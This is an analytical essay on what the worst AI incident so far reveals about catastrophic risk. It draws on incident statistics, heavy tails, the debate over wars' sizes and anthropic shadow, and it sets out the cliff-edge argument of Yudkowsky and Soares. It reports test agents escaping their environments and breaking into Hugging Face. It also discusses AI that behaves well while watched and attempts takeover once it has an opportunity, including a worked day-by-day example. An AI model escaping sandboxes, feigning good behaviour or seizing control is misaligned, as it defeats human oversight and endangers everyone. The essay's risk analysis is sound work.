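# What the worst AI incident so far can and cannot show about the risk of catastrophe

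## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

The risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause harm on a global scale, or help people to cause it. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past ones. Smaller harms are on record, though, and many people judge the danger by the worst of them. They reason that if the worst thing AI has done so far is X, the danger is about the size of X.

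That reasoning can mean at least three things: that the worst incident is a ceiling on future harm, that it is a forecast of the next bad event, or that it is one point on a trend. Each has to be assessed separately, because an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

### Ceiling, forecast and trend

Treating the worst incident as a ceiling means believing that AI cannot do much more harm than it already has. People have made the same inference about floods. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) cites 1962 work by the geographer Robert Kates, who suggested that people on flood plains took the floods they had recently been through as "an upward bound to the size of loss" worth worrying about. Dams and levees seem to have raised the average yearly damage. According to later research that Yudkowsky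 also cites, they made floods rarer, but people took fewer precautions and each flood that did come was much more destructive.

Any claim that harm has a ceiling needs some evidence besides the record of past incidents. We know from the size of a lift, without any accident statistics, that a lift accident can kill no more passengers than fit inside. Past incidents alone can't establish a ceiling, since every worst case after the first exceeded an earlier one that somebody could have mistaken for a ceiling.

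The more modest forecast version is that the next bad event will probably be no worse than the worst one so far, which is true for most technologies in most years. But a forecast can be right nearly every time and still give a badly wrong idea of the total harm. Yudkowsky repeats an example from the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb, about a trader who went six years without a bad quarter, made close to $80 million, and then lost $300 million at once. Anyone who kept forecasting another quarter without a bad loss would have been right about two dozen times in a row, then wrong the one time the trader lost nearly four times everything gained so far.

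The trend version depends on the order and spacing of incidents. A mild worst case can be alarming if last year's was much milder, and a severe one can be fairly reassuring if it is old and nothing since has come near it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. Someone who had put those signs in date order would have had reason to expect something bigger, even though the damage done up to then gave no reason to.

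Drawing the line is much easier afterwards. Yudkowsky makes this point about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal lost its flexibility in the cold. Engineers had seen signs of trouble with the seals. But to prevent the disaster without hindsight, they would have had to act on every warning sign that looked equally serious. So a trend is better evidence when somebody has decided in advance which events count and how to measure them.

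### Incidents, near misses and the size of harm

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or contributed to it. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a drug and the patient ends up in hospital as a result, that is an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines the category broadly to include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A company that infringes copyright while training a model can cause an incident before anyone has used the model.

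A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. For example, the chatbot gives the same wrong dose, but a pharmacist notices. Perset and Aranda put near misses in a separate category, "hazards", along with other potential harms. That is a sensible way to classify events, but a count of incidents in their sense leaves out the events that came closest to being much worse.

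*Severity* is how much harm one incident does, so a crash that kills fifty people is more severe than one that kills one. Perset and Aranda's scale has three steps: incident, serious incident and disaster. An incident is "serious" if, for instance, somebody dies. A serious incident becomes a "disaster" if it disrupts a community or society and may exceed that group's ability to cope. A disaster might strike one town or most of the world, so the scale has no separate step for global harm.

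*Catastrophe* here means harm on that global scale, but writers set the threshold at very different levels. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Other studies set the threshold at the death of more than 10% of humanity, which would be over 800 million people. The second death toll is roughly a hundred times the first, so someone could consistently think the lower threshold likely to be reached and the higher one very unlikely. A percentage for "AI catastrophe" therefore means almost nothing unless the threshold is stated.

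Which incident is the *worst incident so far* also depends on the measure. The incident that killed the most people may not be the one that cost the most money, and the one that could have done the most harm may have done very little.

*Exposure* is how much people use a technology, and so how many chances it has had to do harm. A self-driving system that has killed nobody in a thousand miles has shown very little, while one that has killed nobody in a billion miles has shown a lot. Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of probability and severity. With exposure added, one can write the harm to expect in a year as

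number of uses × chance of an incident per use × average severity.

If people use AI ten times as much and the other two terms stay the same, they should expect ten times as many incidents, even though no system has become more dangerous. So a change in the number of incidents doesn't by itself show a change in how dangerous AI systems are.

The average severity in that product can be hard to estimate because severities may have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, huge events account for much of the total harm. Most earthquakes, for example, kill nobody, but a few kill tens of thousands. Yudkowsky gives the toy example of an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It looks reliably profitable but loses $10.20 per round on average. With a heavy tail, the typical incident is a poor guide to the average one, and a short record may contain none of the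 huge events.

A *warning shot* is a limited but alarming event that reveals a larger danger in time to act. The forum essay *Preparing for a warning shot* uses a narrower definition, "a non-existential public display of misalignment", meaning that an AI system visibly pursues aims its makers did not intend and humanity survives. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the phrase for the Hugging Face break-in. The term assumes that the event reveals a larger danger, so two people can agree on every fact about the break-in and still disagree about whether it was a warning shot or just a security bug that the company has since fixed.

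### Cliff edges in nuclear safety

The phrase "cliff edge" comes from engineering. The safety and security glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a cliff edge effect as an instance of severely abnormal conditions caused by "an abrupt transition from one status ...", which is itself caused by a small change in a parameter or input. An accident therefore doesn't qualify just because it is large.

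*«Cliff Edge Effects» in Safety Justification and Operation of NPP Units* (2022) gives a physical example, which engineers call departure from nucleate boiling. Water cools a nuclear fuel rod partly by boiling off its surface in small bubbles. Past a certain flow of heat, the bubbles merge into a film of steam. Steam carries heat away much less well than water does, so a small increase in power makes the temperature of the rod's metal casing shoot up. The same paper shows that people are still finding such effects, even in a mature industry. It describes a previously unknown one, in which impurities and borates settle on the casing and heat it, though the existing design kept the plant safe.

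Engineers respond by leaving a margin between normal operation and the edge. *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), a summary by the engineering firm SGH of a publication on IAEA requirements, lists the need for adequate margins of this kind among the lessons of the Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan.

But leaving a margin requires knowing which parameter matters and roughly where the threshold lies. A thought experiment from Yudkowsky, originally meant to illustrate overconfident experts, shows what happens without that knowledge. Imagine an explosive powerful enough to wreck the planet, which detonates if a strong enough radio signal reaches it. An expert puts the critical strength at around 4,000 terawatts, is 99% confident that it is above 500, and calls 10 impossible. Now suppose people have been broadcasting at 5 terawatts for decades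 without an incident. They have learned that the threshold is above 5 terawatts, but nothing about how bad it would be to cross it.

### What a cliff edge could mean for AI

People who borrow the phrase for AI have at least three different things in mind.

One is a jump in capability. An AI system, or the next model in a series, suddenly becomes able to do things its predecessors could not do at all, perhaps because of a new training method or because AI has begun to speed up AI research. Here the edge is in the technology, and a plot of test scores over time would show a break.

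Another is a jump in consequences while capability rises smoothly. Suppose a cyberattack takes twenty steps and fails if any one of them fails. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack about 12% of the time. At 99% per step it will complete the attack about 82% of the time, so a steady improvement in skill takes the harm from unlikely to likely. The jump can also come from the world around the system, even if the AI itself has not improved. Chin calls such routes to harm non-linear and gives the example of a highly optimised supply chain, where a minor disruption can set off feedback loops and bring down far more than the part that failed.

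The remaining meaning is a change in behaviour once a system has a real opportunity. A bookkeeper who is willing to steal may handle the petty cash honestly for ten years, just as an honest one would, until he gets sole control of the company's accounts. An AI system that pursued aims of its own might likewise behave well while it was too weak, or too closely watched, to gain anything by behaving badly. Its behaviour could then change without any change in its capability at that moment.

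The meaning a speaker intends matters because different evidence bears on each one. Capability tests can detect a jump in capability if someone runs them often enough. They help less with a jump in consequences, since scores may rise smoothly up to the edge. A change in behaviour is the hardest to predict, because test results and the incident record could both look fine until the opportunity arises. There may also be no edge. Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as separate risks, and only the sudden kind fits the metaphor.

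### Three positions

The **cliff-edge argument** is that the danger of catastrophe appears only once AI systems pass some threshold, in any of the senses above, so people can learn little about that danger from the harms that systems below the threshold have done.

The **gradual-escalation view** is that AI systems would fail in partial and clumsy ways before they could fail catastrophically. Incidents would grow visibly, so anyone tracking them would have warning.

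The **observed-harm view** is that judgements and policy should rest on harms that have occurred rather than theoretical ones, because people can count actual harms, check them and trace their causes.

The last two positions both rely on the record, but for different reasons. Gradual escalation is a prediction about the order of events, so what happens could prove it wrong. The observed-harm view is a rule about which evidence to act on, and someone could follow it without any opinion on whether failures will grow.

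### What makes an observation evidence

An observation is evidence for hypothesis A over hypothesis B if it is more likely when A is true than when B is true. The larger the ratio between those two likelihoods, the stronger the evidence. If the likelihoods are equal, the observation doesn't favor either hypothesis, however striking it may be.

People are bad at this, as the psychologist Peter Wason found in a 1960 experiment that Yudkowsky describes. Wason told subjects that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a secret rule and let them test other triplets until they felt sure what the rule was. Someone who guessed "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and confidently announce the guess. The real rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Since 8-10-12 fits both rules, the answer would be "yes" under either and could not distinguish them. Testing 1-2-3 would have distinguished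 them, because it fits only the real rule. Only 21% of the subjects found the rule.

The fact that no AI system has caused a catastrophe is strong evidence against the idea that systems like today's cause one in most years, because if that were true, we would very likely have seen one. But it barely helps us decide whether AI will never be able to cause a catastrophe or will be able to once it passes a threshold it hasn't reached, because we would expect the record we have in either case. Similarly, the bookkeeper's ten clean years are strong evidence against careless theft but hardly any evidence against a thief who is willing to wait.

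The ratio also helps explain why an alarming event can barely change some people's estimate of the risk. A comment under the forum post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study that put a hypothetical series of escalating warning shots to sceptics of AI risk. Even if the series ended with 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage, the sceptics would raise their estimate only from 0.10% to 0.25%. This implies that they consider such a series about two and a half times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who thinks AI would almost never kill 100,000 people unless worse was to come should raise their estimate much more after the same events.

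## What statistics can infer from a worst case on record

We can infer the most from a record when a single unchanging process produces every event in it, as with repeated tosses of the same coin. AI doesn't meet that condition, but this ideal case shows the most we could learn from a worst incident.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose a surgeon has carried out an operation 100 times and no patient has died. The risk of death is probably not zero, but it can't be very high, or somebody would probably have died by now. If each operation carries an independent risk p, the chance of n operations in a row without a death is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n independent trials without an event, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its probability is roughly 3/n, or 3% for this surgeon. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering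 and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

The bound shrinks as the clean record grows, but it never reaches zero. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can conclude that fewer than 15% of pages have one. After 200 clean pages, the figure is 1.5%.

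The bound 3/n is the highest risk that is still reasonably plausible given the record, though people sometimes misread it as an estimate of the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism, so a total built from ten of them may greatly overstate the danger.

An older formula, Laplace's *rule of succession*, gives a best guess. It initially assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without the event, the probability that it happens on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). For the proofreader's next page, that gives 1/22, or about 4.5%, well under the 15% bound. The starting assumption strongly affects the result when n is small. With no trials, for example, the rule gives 50%. Someone with good reasons to think an event is rare or common should start from those reasons instead.

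### How often a record falls

Now suppose bad events have already happened, with different severities, and we want to know whether the worst one will keep its place. Take n past events and the next m. If the same process produces all of them independently, the most severe of the n + m events is equally likely to be any one of them. The chance that it is among the next m is therefore

m / (n + m).

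After 20 incidents, the next one has a 1 in 21 chance of being the worst yet, but the next 20 together have a 50% chance of including a new worst case. These figures assume that no two incidents are equally severe, but they don't depend on how severe incidents tend to be. So even when the worst incident on record is a good guide to the next event, it can be a poor guide to the next 20.

Under an unchanging process, records also become rarer as the list grows. The expected number of records in n events is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about five in the first 100 events and seven in the first 565. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used this to check whether the process was unchanging for 565 armed conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, and found that records arrived at roughly the expected pace. If AI incidents kept setting records much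 faster than that, it would be evidence that incidents were getting worse. More use of AI could not explain the faster pace, because it adds incidents without making a given incident more likely to be a record.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Even if a process never changes, its failure rate can be too low to measure. The most commonly quoted requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

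They then consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability for this observer that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is the formula for records in another form. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion more hours without a failure requires a billion such hours of testing first, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

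Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculate how long testers would have to wait to see one failure in a system that should fail with probability one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, 114,155 years with 10 copies, and still 114 years with 10,000. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

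Testers improve a program by fixing the bugs they find, and perhaps one could extrapolate that improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

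Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, leaving the ones that cause rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running. They also mention US telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Mass use can accumulate far more operating hours than laboratory tests can. A program running on ten million machines would reach Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours in about six weeks, and widely used AI has the same advantage. But those hours bound the failure rate only for the version people were using, in the conditions in which they used it. An engineer can often test a bridge under a heavier load than it will carry and infer that it is safe under a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini argue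 that this reasoning normally fails for software, because failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

The problem has persisted since 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that a 2010 edition of an international standard for safety-critical electronics still treats ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing. Anyone who believes a complex system will fail less than once in a billion hours must be relying mostly on something other than its test record, such as an understanding of how it works.

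### Why a record is no ceiling

The formula m/(n + m) gives the chance that a record is broken, but not by how much. The size of the increase depends on the tail of the distribution.

For a *Pareto* distribution, the standard model of a heavy tail, the probability that an event's severity exceeds x is proportional to x^(−a). The exponent a measures how quickly large events become rare, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Let M be the worst severity so far. Among future events that exceed M, the share that exceed 10M is

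(10M)^(−a) / M^(−a) = 10^(−a).

With a = 2, an event that breaks the record has a 1% chance of being more than ten times as bad as the old record. With a = 1 the chance is 10%, and with a = 0.5 it is 32%. These chances don't depend on M, the severity of the old record. The median record-breaking event is twice as bad as the old record when a = 1, and four times as bad when a = 0.5.

Human height is very different. The tallest man on record was 2.72 metres, and if anyone is ever taller, it will be by a few centimetres. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines what Americans would look like if their heights had the same average as now but followed a heavy-tailed distribution. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past a line of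 them would see long runs of tiny people and might reasonably conclude that tall people don't exist.

The average of such a sample is usually too low, because most samples miss the rare, very large events. When a is 1 or less, a Pareto distribution with no upper limit has an infinite average. War deaths can't be infinite, so Cirillo and Taleb capped them at the world's population and fitted a heavy-tailed distribution below the cap. They scaled past death tolls up to the population of 2015 and looked at conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths. The average was 17.7 million deaths in the data and 36.9 million, about twice as high, under the fitted distribution.

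A handful of events is too few for a precise estimate of the exponent a, though, and a Pareto curve that fits the known events may not continue beyond them, for example because there is a cap on how large an event can be. A heavy tail is a reason not to treat the worst case as a ceiling, but it doesn't by itself show that something ten times worse is physically possible. A war ten times worse than the Second World War clearly is possible. Cirillo and Taleb put the deaths in that war at about 73 million, and ten times that is roughly a tenth of the world's population in 2015.

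### The dispute over the sizes of wars

Researchers have also disagreed about what a long period with few major wars shows. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence has declined. He counted the "Long Peace" since 1945, in which wars between great powers and between developed states fell nearly to zero, as part of that decline. Taleb answered that the Long Peace is a statistical illusion.

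In Cirillo and Taleb's data, wars that killed more than 5 million people began on average 93 years apart, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Sixty or seventy years without such a war is therefore unremarkable, so they conclude that the data are evidence neither for nor against a real change.

Clauset tested the idea on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting only battle deaths. Wars with at least 26,625 such deaths, the deadliest quarter, began about every 6.2 years before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards. He also simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed, and 62% of them contained a quiet period at least as long and as peaceful as the postwar one. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance. The same constant-risk model gives a 43% chance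 per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

The simple formula for records gives a surprisingly similar figure. Wars in Clauset's data began every 1.91 years on average, so a century should bring about 52 more. After 95 wars, the chance that the next 52 include a new record is 52/147, or 35%, a calculation that doesn't use the size of any war. The fitted tail can then be used to estimate how far a new war might exceed the record. Clauset's estimate corresponds to a = 0.53 and Cirillo and Taleb's to about 0.67, so a war that beat the record would have a 20% to 30% chance of being at least ten times as deadly, if the fitted curve still held at that size.

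There are good objections to reading "no detectable change" as "no change". Clauset's 62% is the chance that a quiet period turns up somewhere in the simulated history. If large wars kept arriving at their earlier average rate, a simple Poisson calculation gives only about a 6% chance of seeing five or fewer in the particular 64 years that began in 1940. A defender of the unchanging model can answer that people picked 1940 because they already knew a quiet period followed. Both points are fair, and with so few large wars, the result depends heavily on the choice of window.

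Researchers who use other methods do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled battle deaths in wars of all sizes, not only the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely turning point. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994. *Pi-Change* (2026) also supports the Long Peace, but it is a less independent test because its method uses the major wars as prior information about where the breaks are likely. A shift in the size of ordinary wars is also weaker evidence about the most extreme wars, which matter most here.

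Whether war appears to have declined also depends on the measure. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports little evidence of a decline in raw battle deaths, but finds one after adjusting for population. Clauset is wary of that adjustment. Dividing by world population amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would kill more people if more people lived in Canada, and because population has grown so much, it nearly always produces an apparent decline.

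In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker says he never offered the Long Peace as a forecast. He agrees that war sizes have a heavy tail and that nobody can put an upper bound on the damage a future war might do. His argument for a real change relies largely on evidence other than death tolls: states have almost stopped conquering territory, conscription has declined, and developed countries no longer plan for war with one another. This method seems right to me, and Clauset has said something similar. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he said that it would take 100 to 140 years to detect a real change from only how often wars happen and how many people they kill, but that a model that included who was fighting, where and why might shorten the wait.

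Pinker also observes that war could have become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive. A long peace is evidence about how likely war is, but it has very little bearing on how destructive the worst possible war would be.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied yearly deaths within conflicts from 1946 to 2008 and found that escalation was essential to producing the largest conflicts. But deaths could rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next, and falls of the same size were about as likely. A rise in deaths is therefore a warning, though possibly a short one, and many growing conflicts will shrink again.

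### When the process changes

All the formulas so far assume that future events will come from the same process as past ones. That assumption fails for AI in at least two ways, because people use AI more each year and the systems become more capable.

An old record offers little reassurance if exposure is rising, even when incidents become no more harmful. Suppose use and the number of incidents both double every year, while the average incident stays as harmful as before. Next year will then bring about as many incidents as all earlier years combined. In the formula for records, m is about equal to n, so there is a 50% chance of a new worst case next year, and the same chance the year after.

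Suppose capability also rises, so that an incident of any given kind does twice as much harm as it would have a year earlier. With a Pareto tail of a = 1, doubling every severity has the same effect on the far tail as doubling the number of incidents. Extreme incidents then become four times as common each year, and the chance of a new record rises to about 75% a year, even though the example assumes no threshold or sudden jump.

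The rule of three has a related problem when a model is replaced. If people have used last year's model for a million tasks without a certain kind of failure, they can bound the rate of that failure on such tasks at about 3 in a million. The model that replaces it starts with no record of its own, and how far the old record applies depends on how similar the two models are. Littlewood and Strigini call for a measure of similarity between software products, which they say does not exist. Even repairing a known bug can introduce a worse one, so they would want a long run without failures after the repair before trusting the program again.

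A change can also bring kinds of event that aren't on the record. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It distinguishes harms that have happened, harms that someone has imagined but that haven't happened, and harms nobody has thought of. Fitting a curve to past losses, as an insurer might, covers only the first kind. The paper proposes writing detailed disaster scenarios and having underwriters put probabilities and costs on them. This helps with the imagined harms, though the probabilities then depend on judgement rather than counting.

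### What a quiet record does to three hypotheses

When more than one process is possible, how much a quiet record should shift belief between them depends on how likely that record was under each. Suppose someone is 60% confident that AI is safe, meaning it will never cause a catastrophe. They give 20% to AI being dangerous with harms that grow visibly first, and 20% to AI being dangerous only past a cliff. Then several years go by without a severe incident. They think this was certain to happen if AI is safe or if the danger lies beyond a cliff that nobody has reached, but had only a 30% chance of happening if harms grow first.

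Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the quiet record under that hypothesis, then divides each product by their sum, here 0.60 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.86.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a quiet record | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 60% | 1 | 70% |
| Dangerous, harms grow first | 20% | 0.3 | 7% |
| Dangerous past a cliff | 20% | 1 | 23% |

The total probability of danger has fallen from 40% to 30%, so the quiet record is good news and this person should say so. But the cliff now accounts for more than three quarters of that danger, up from half. Its own probability has risen slightly, because some of the probability shifted to it from the hypothesis that became less likely.

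More quiet years would lower the total further, but never below 25%, because even if visible growth were ruled out completely, the other two hypotheses would keep their starting ratio of 60 to 20. That minimum comes entirely from the starting probabilities. Whether 20% was a sensible figure for the cliff depends on arguments about how AI systems develop, and the quiet record can't settle it.

The floor also depends on the cliff hypothesis being vague about when the danger begins. If its supporters had thought there was a 30% chance of reaching the cliff by now, with results that everyone would have noticed, the chance of a quiet record under their hypothesis would be 0.7, and its probability would fall from 20% to 17.5%. Pinker complains that after every failed prediction of disaster, worst-case forecasters can say "Just you wait!", which makes their claims impossible to refute. That complaint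 is fair if they always place the cliff just ahead, but a forecast that says when the danger begins can lose support when that time passes without disaster.

If an incident would raise someone's estimate of the risk as a warning sign, its absence must lower that estimate. Otherwise they would expect their estimate to rise, and should raise it now. This principle, called *conservation of expected evidence*, says that the present estimate must equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is.

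Take someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and thinks there is a 10% chance of a certain serious incident this year. If the incident would raise their estimate to 5%, then their estimate x after a year without it must satisfy

0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × x = 1%,

which makes x about 0.56%. The fall is much smaller than the possible rise, and properly so, because the incident was unlikely in the first place. But it isn't zero. Nearly halving a risk estimate after one quiet year is a substantial change, and anyone who finds it too large has to give up part of the rise to 5%, or think the incident less likely.

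With these numbers, this person must also believe that the incident is more likely this year if a catastrophe is coming (50%) than if it isn't (just under 10%). Someone who thinks a catastrophe would come without any warning can't treat the incident as strong evidence for one, and so has no reason to relax when the incident doesn't happen. They would be inconsistent if they dismissed the quiet years and then cited the first bad incident as proof.

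### Whether survivors can trust their own record

A quiet record may also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. People can't find their own extinction in the historical record, because nobody would be left to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the past look safer than it was. The title refers to the part of possible history that no living observer could have seen.

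Their simplest example is a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, 5 have one that humanity survives, and 45 have one that kills everyone. People are left to examine the geology in 55 worlds, and they will find an eruption in only 5 of those, or 9%. The survivors therefore see eruptions about 5.5 times less often than they occur. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero, and they conclude that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly cause extinction.

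Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors see too few eruptions, but thinks the argument leaves out the fact that their survival is itself evidence. In the example, a world has a 55% chance of surviving one period and about a 0.25% chance of surviving ten. If eruptions had only a 5% chance per period, a world would have about a 63% chance of surviving ten. Surviving that long is therefore around 250 times as likely at the lower rate, so people who find that their world has lasted ten periods have evidence for that rate.

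Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. Let p be the chance of an eruption per period and q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a history with k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k.

The last factor doesn't contain p, so it doesn't affect which value of p fits the history best. The rest is the ordinary formula for estimating a coin's bias from k heads in n tosses. Thomas imagines a man tossing a coin near a dog that sometimes barks at heads. If the dog stays quiet, the man learns nothing more about the coin, because he has already counted the heads. The general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* contains the same factor. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also defends the ordinary way of estimating catastrophic risk from history.

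The dispute is over whether people may count their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Those who say no often compare it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, which catches no small fish however many there are. Thomas replies that the comparison works only because the size of the holes doesn't depend on the fish in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish there, large holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small ones. Survival is similar, because a world with frequent fatal eruptions is much less likely to have anyone left in it. He also imagines a Martian who watches from safety and would exist whatever happened on Earth. The Martian could treat Earth's survival as evidence, and Thomas argues that people on Earth should reach the same estimate.

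I find Thomas's argument stronger, but it matters less for AI than the attention it gets might suggest. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which have long geological records. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would leave the other 90% to record it. The shadow could matter for extinction, but even if Thomas is right to count survival as evidence, people have so far survived only existing AI systems, not the ones the cliff-edge argument is about.

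## The argument that danger begins past a threshold, and the reply that failures would grow first

The best-known version of the cliff-edge argument comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book is about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outdoes people at almost every mental task, and *alignment*, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intended. It divides the future into two periods, called Before and After. In the first, AI systems can't kill everyone or stop people from changing the systems' goals. In the second, they could kill everyone if they tried. People can study and correct a failure only if it happens Before, because a failure After would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

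### The argument step by step

1. Researchers can safely experiment only on AIs that could not win a conflict with humanity, because a failed experiment on a stronger AI might kill the experimenters along with everyone else.
2. The alignment methods they develop in this way have to go on working once AIs could win.
3. The two situations differ in a way that no experiment can remove. An AI Before has no realistic option of taking over. An AI After has that option and knows it.
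4. So anyone who expects a method to carry over is relying on a theory of how AI behaviour changes when the option appears, and nobody can fully test that theory beforehand.
5. Theories about how a complicated system will behave in new conditions often turn out wrong on the first try. Here the first try may be the last.

These steps don't require a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. They depend mostly on the claim that a real opportunity to take over can't be reproduced in a test. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, the book's online supplement, illustrates this with a co-worker called Bob. You are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town and watch whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job. A Bob who plans to send the army to intimidate parliament would behave as well in the town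 as an honest Bob, so the test catches only a Bob who is too impulsive to wait.

Researchers might improve the test by tricking an AI into believing it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that falls for a fake weapon is less capable than one that would see through it, and that being told it has a weapon is different from having built one. Researchers might also try to read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That could help, but the prediction would depend on a theory of how the AI thinks, and its thinking is likely to change as it or its successors become superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection to having several superintelligences police one another, which might work but would have to work the first time.

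The supplement also gives a good example of how a large body of evidence can turn out to come from the wrong conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions across a huge range of cases, yet it fails at close to the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only hints were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. If aliens had then offered Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threatened to destroy it for failing, a regulator who refused because of Mercury's orbit would have been right, though the decision would have looked ridiculous. But the example doesn't show how often theories fail in this way, and Newton's mechanics was good enough to put astronauts on the Moon at the first attempted landing.

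### Why smooth progress does not remove the gap

People often object that AI improves gradually, so there will be no sharp line between Before and After. Yudkowsky replies that the methods developed Before must still work After, however gradual the change is.

A commenter in the same discussion gave a worked example. Suppose an AI's estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will make an attempt once that estimate reaches 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days, then makes an all-out attempt on day 23. Its behaviour changes suddenly even though its capability has risen smoothly. A cautious company might trick the AI into thinking its chances are five points better than they are. The AI would then make its attempt on day 18, when its true chance of success is 18%. The company would probably stop it and learn a great deal, but would be risking everything.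 In reality, nobody knows where the AI's threshold is, or whether it has one.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives historical cases in which events unfolded gradually and people still got no second try. NASA's Mars Observer flew for 330 days before contact was lost, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA lost the spacecraft despite having vacuum chambers, experience from earlier probes and an essentially exact knowledge of the relevant physics. France drew on lessons from the First World War when it built the Maginot Line, and its generals thought a German army would need at least three days to get through the Ardennes forest. The invasion of 1940 was continuous, with one battalion crossing after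 another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions.

An error on the Viking 1 lander disabled the means of correcting errors. Engineers could update the lander's software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. After that, the lander could not receive updates, including one to undo the mistake.

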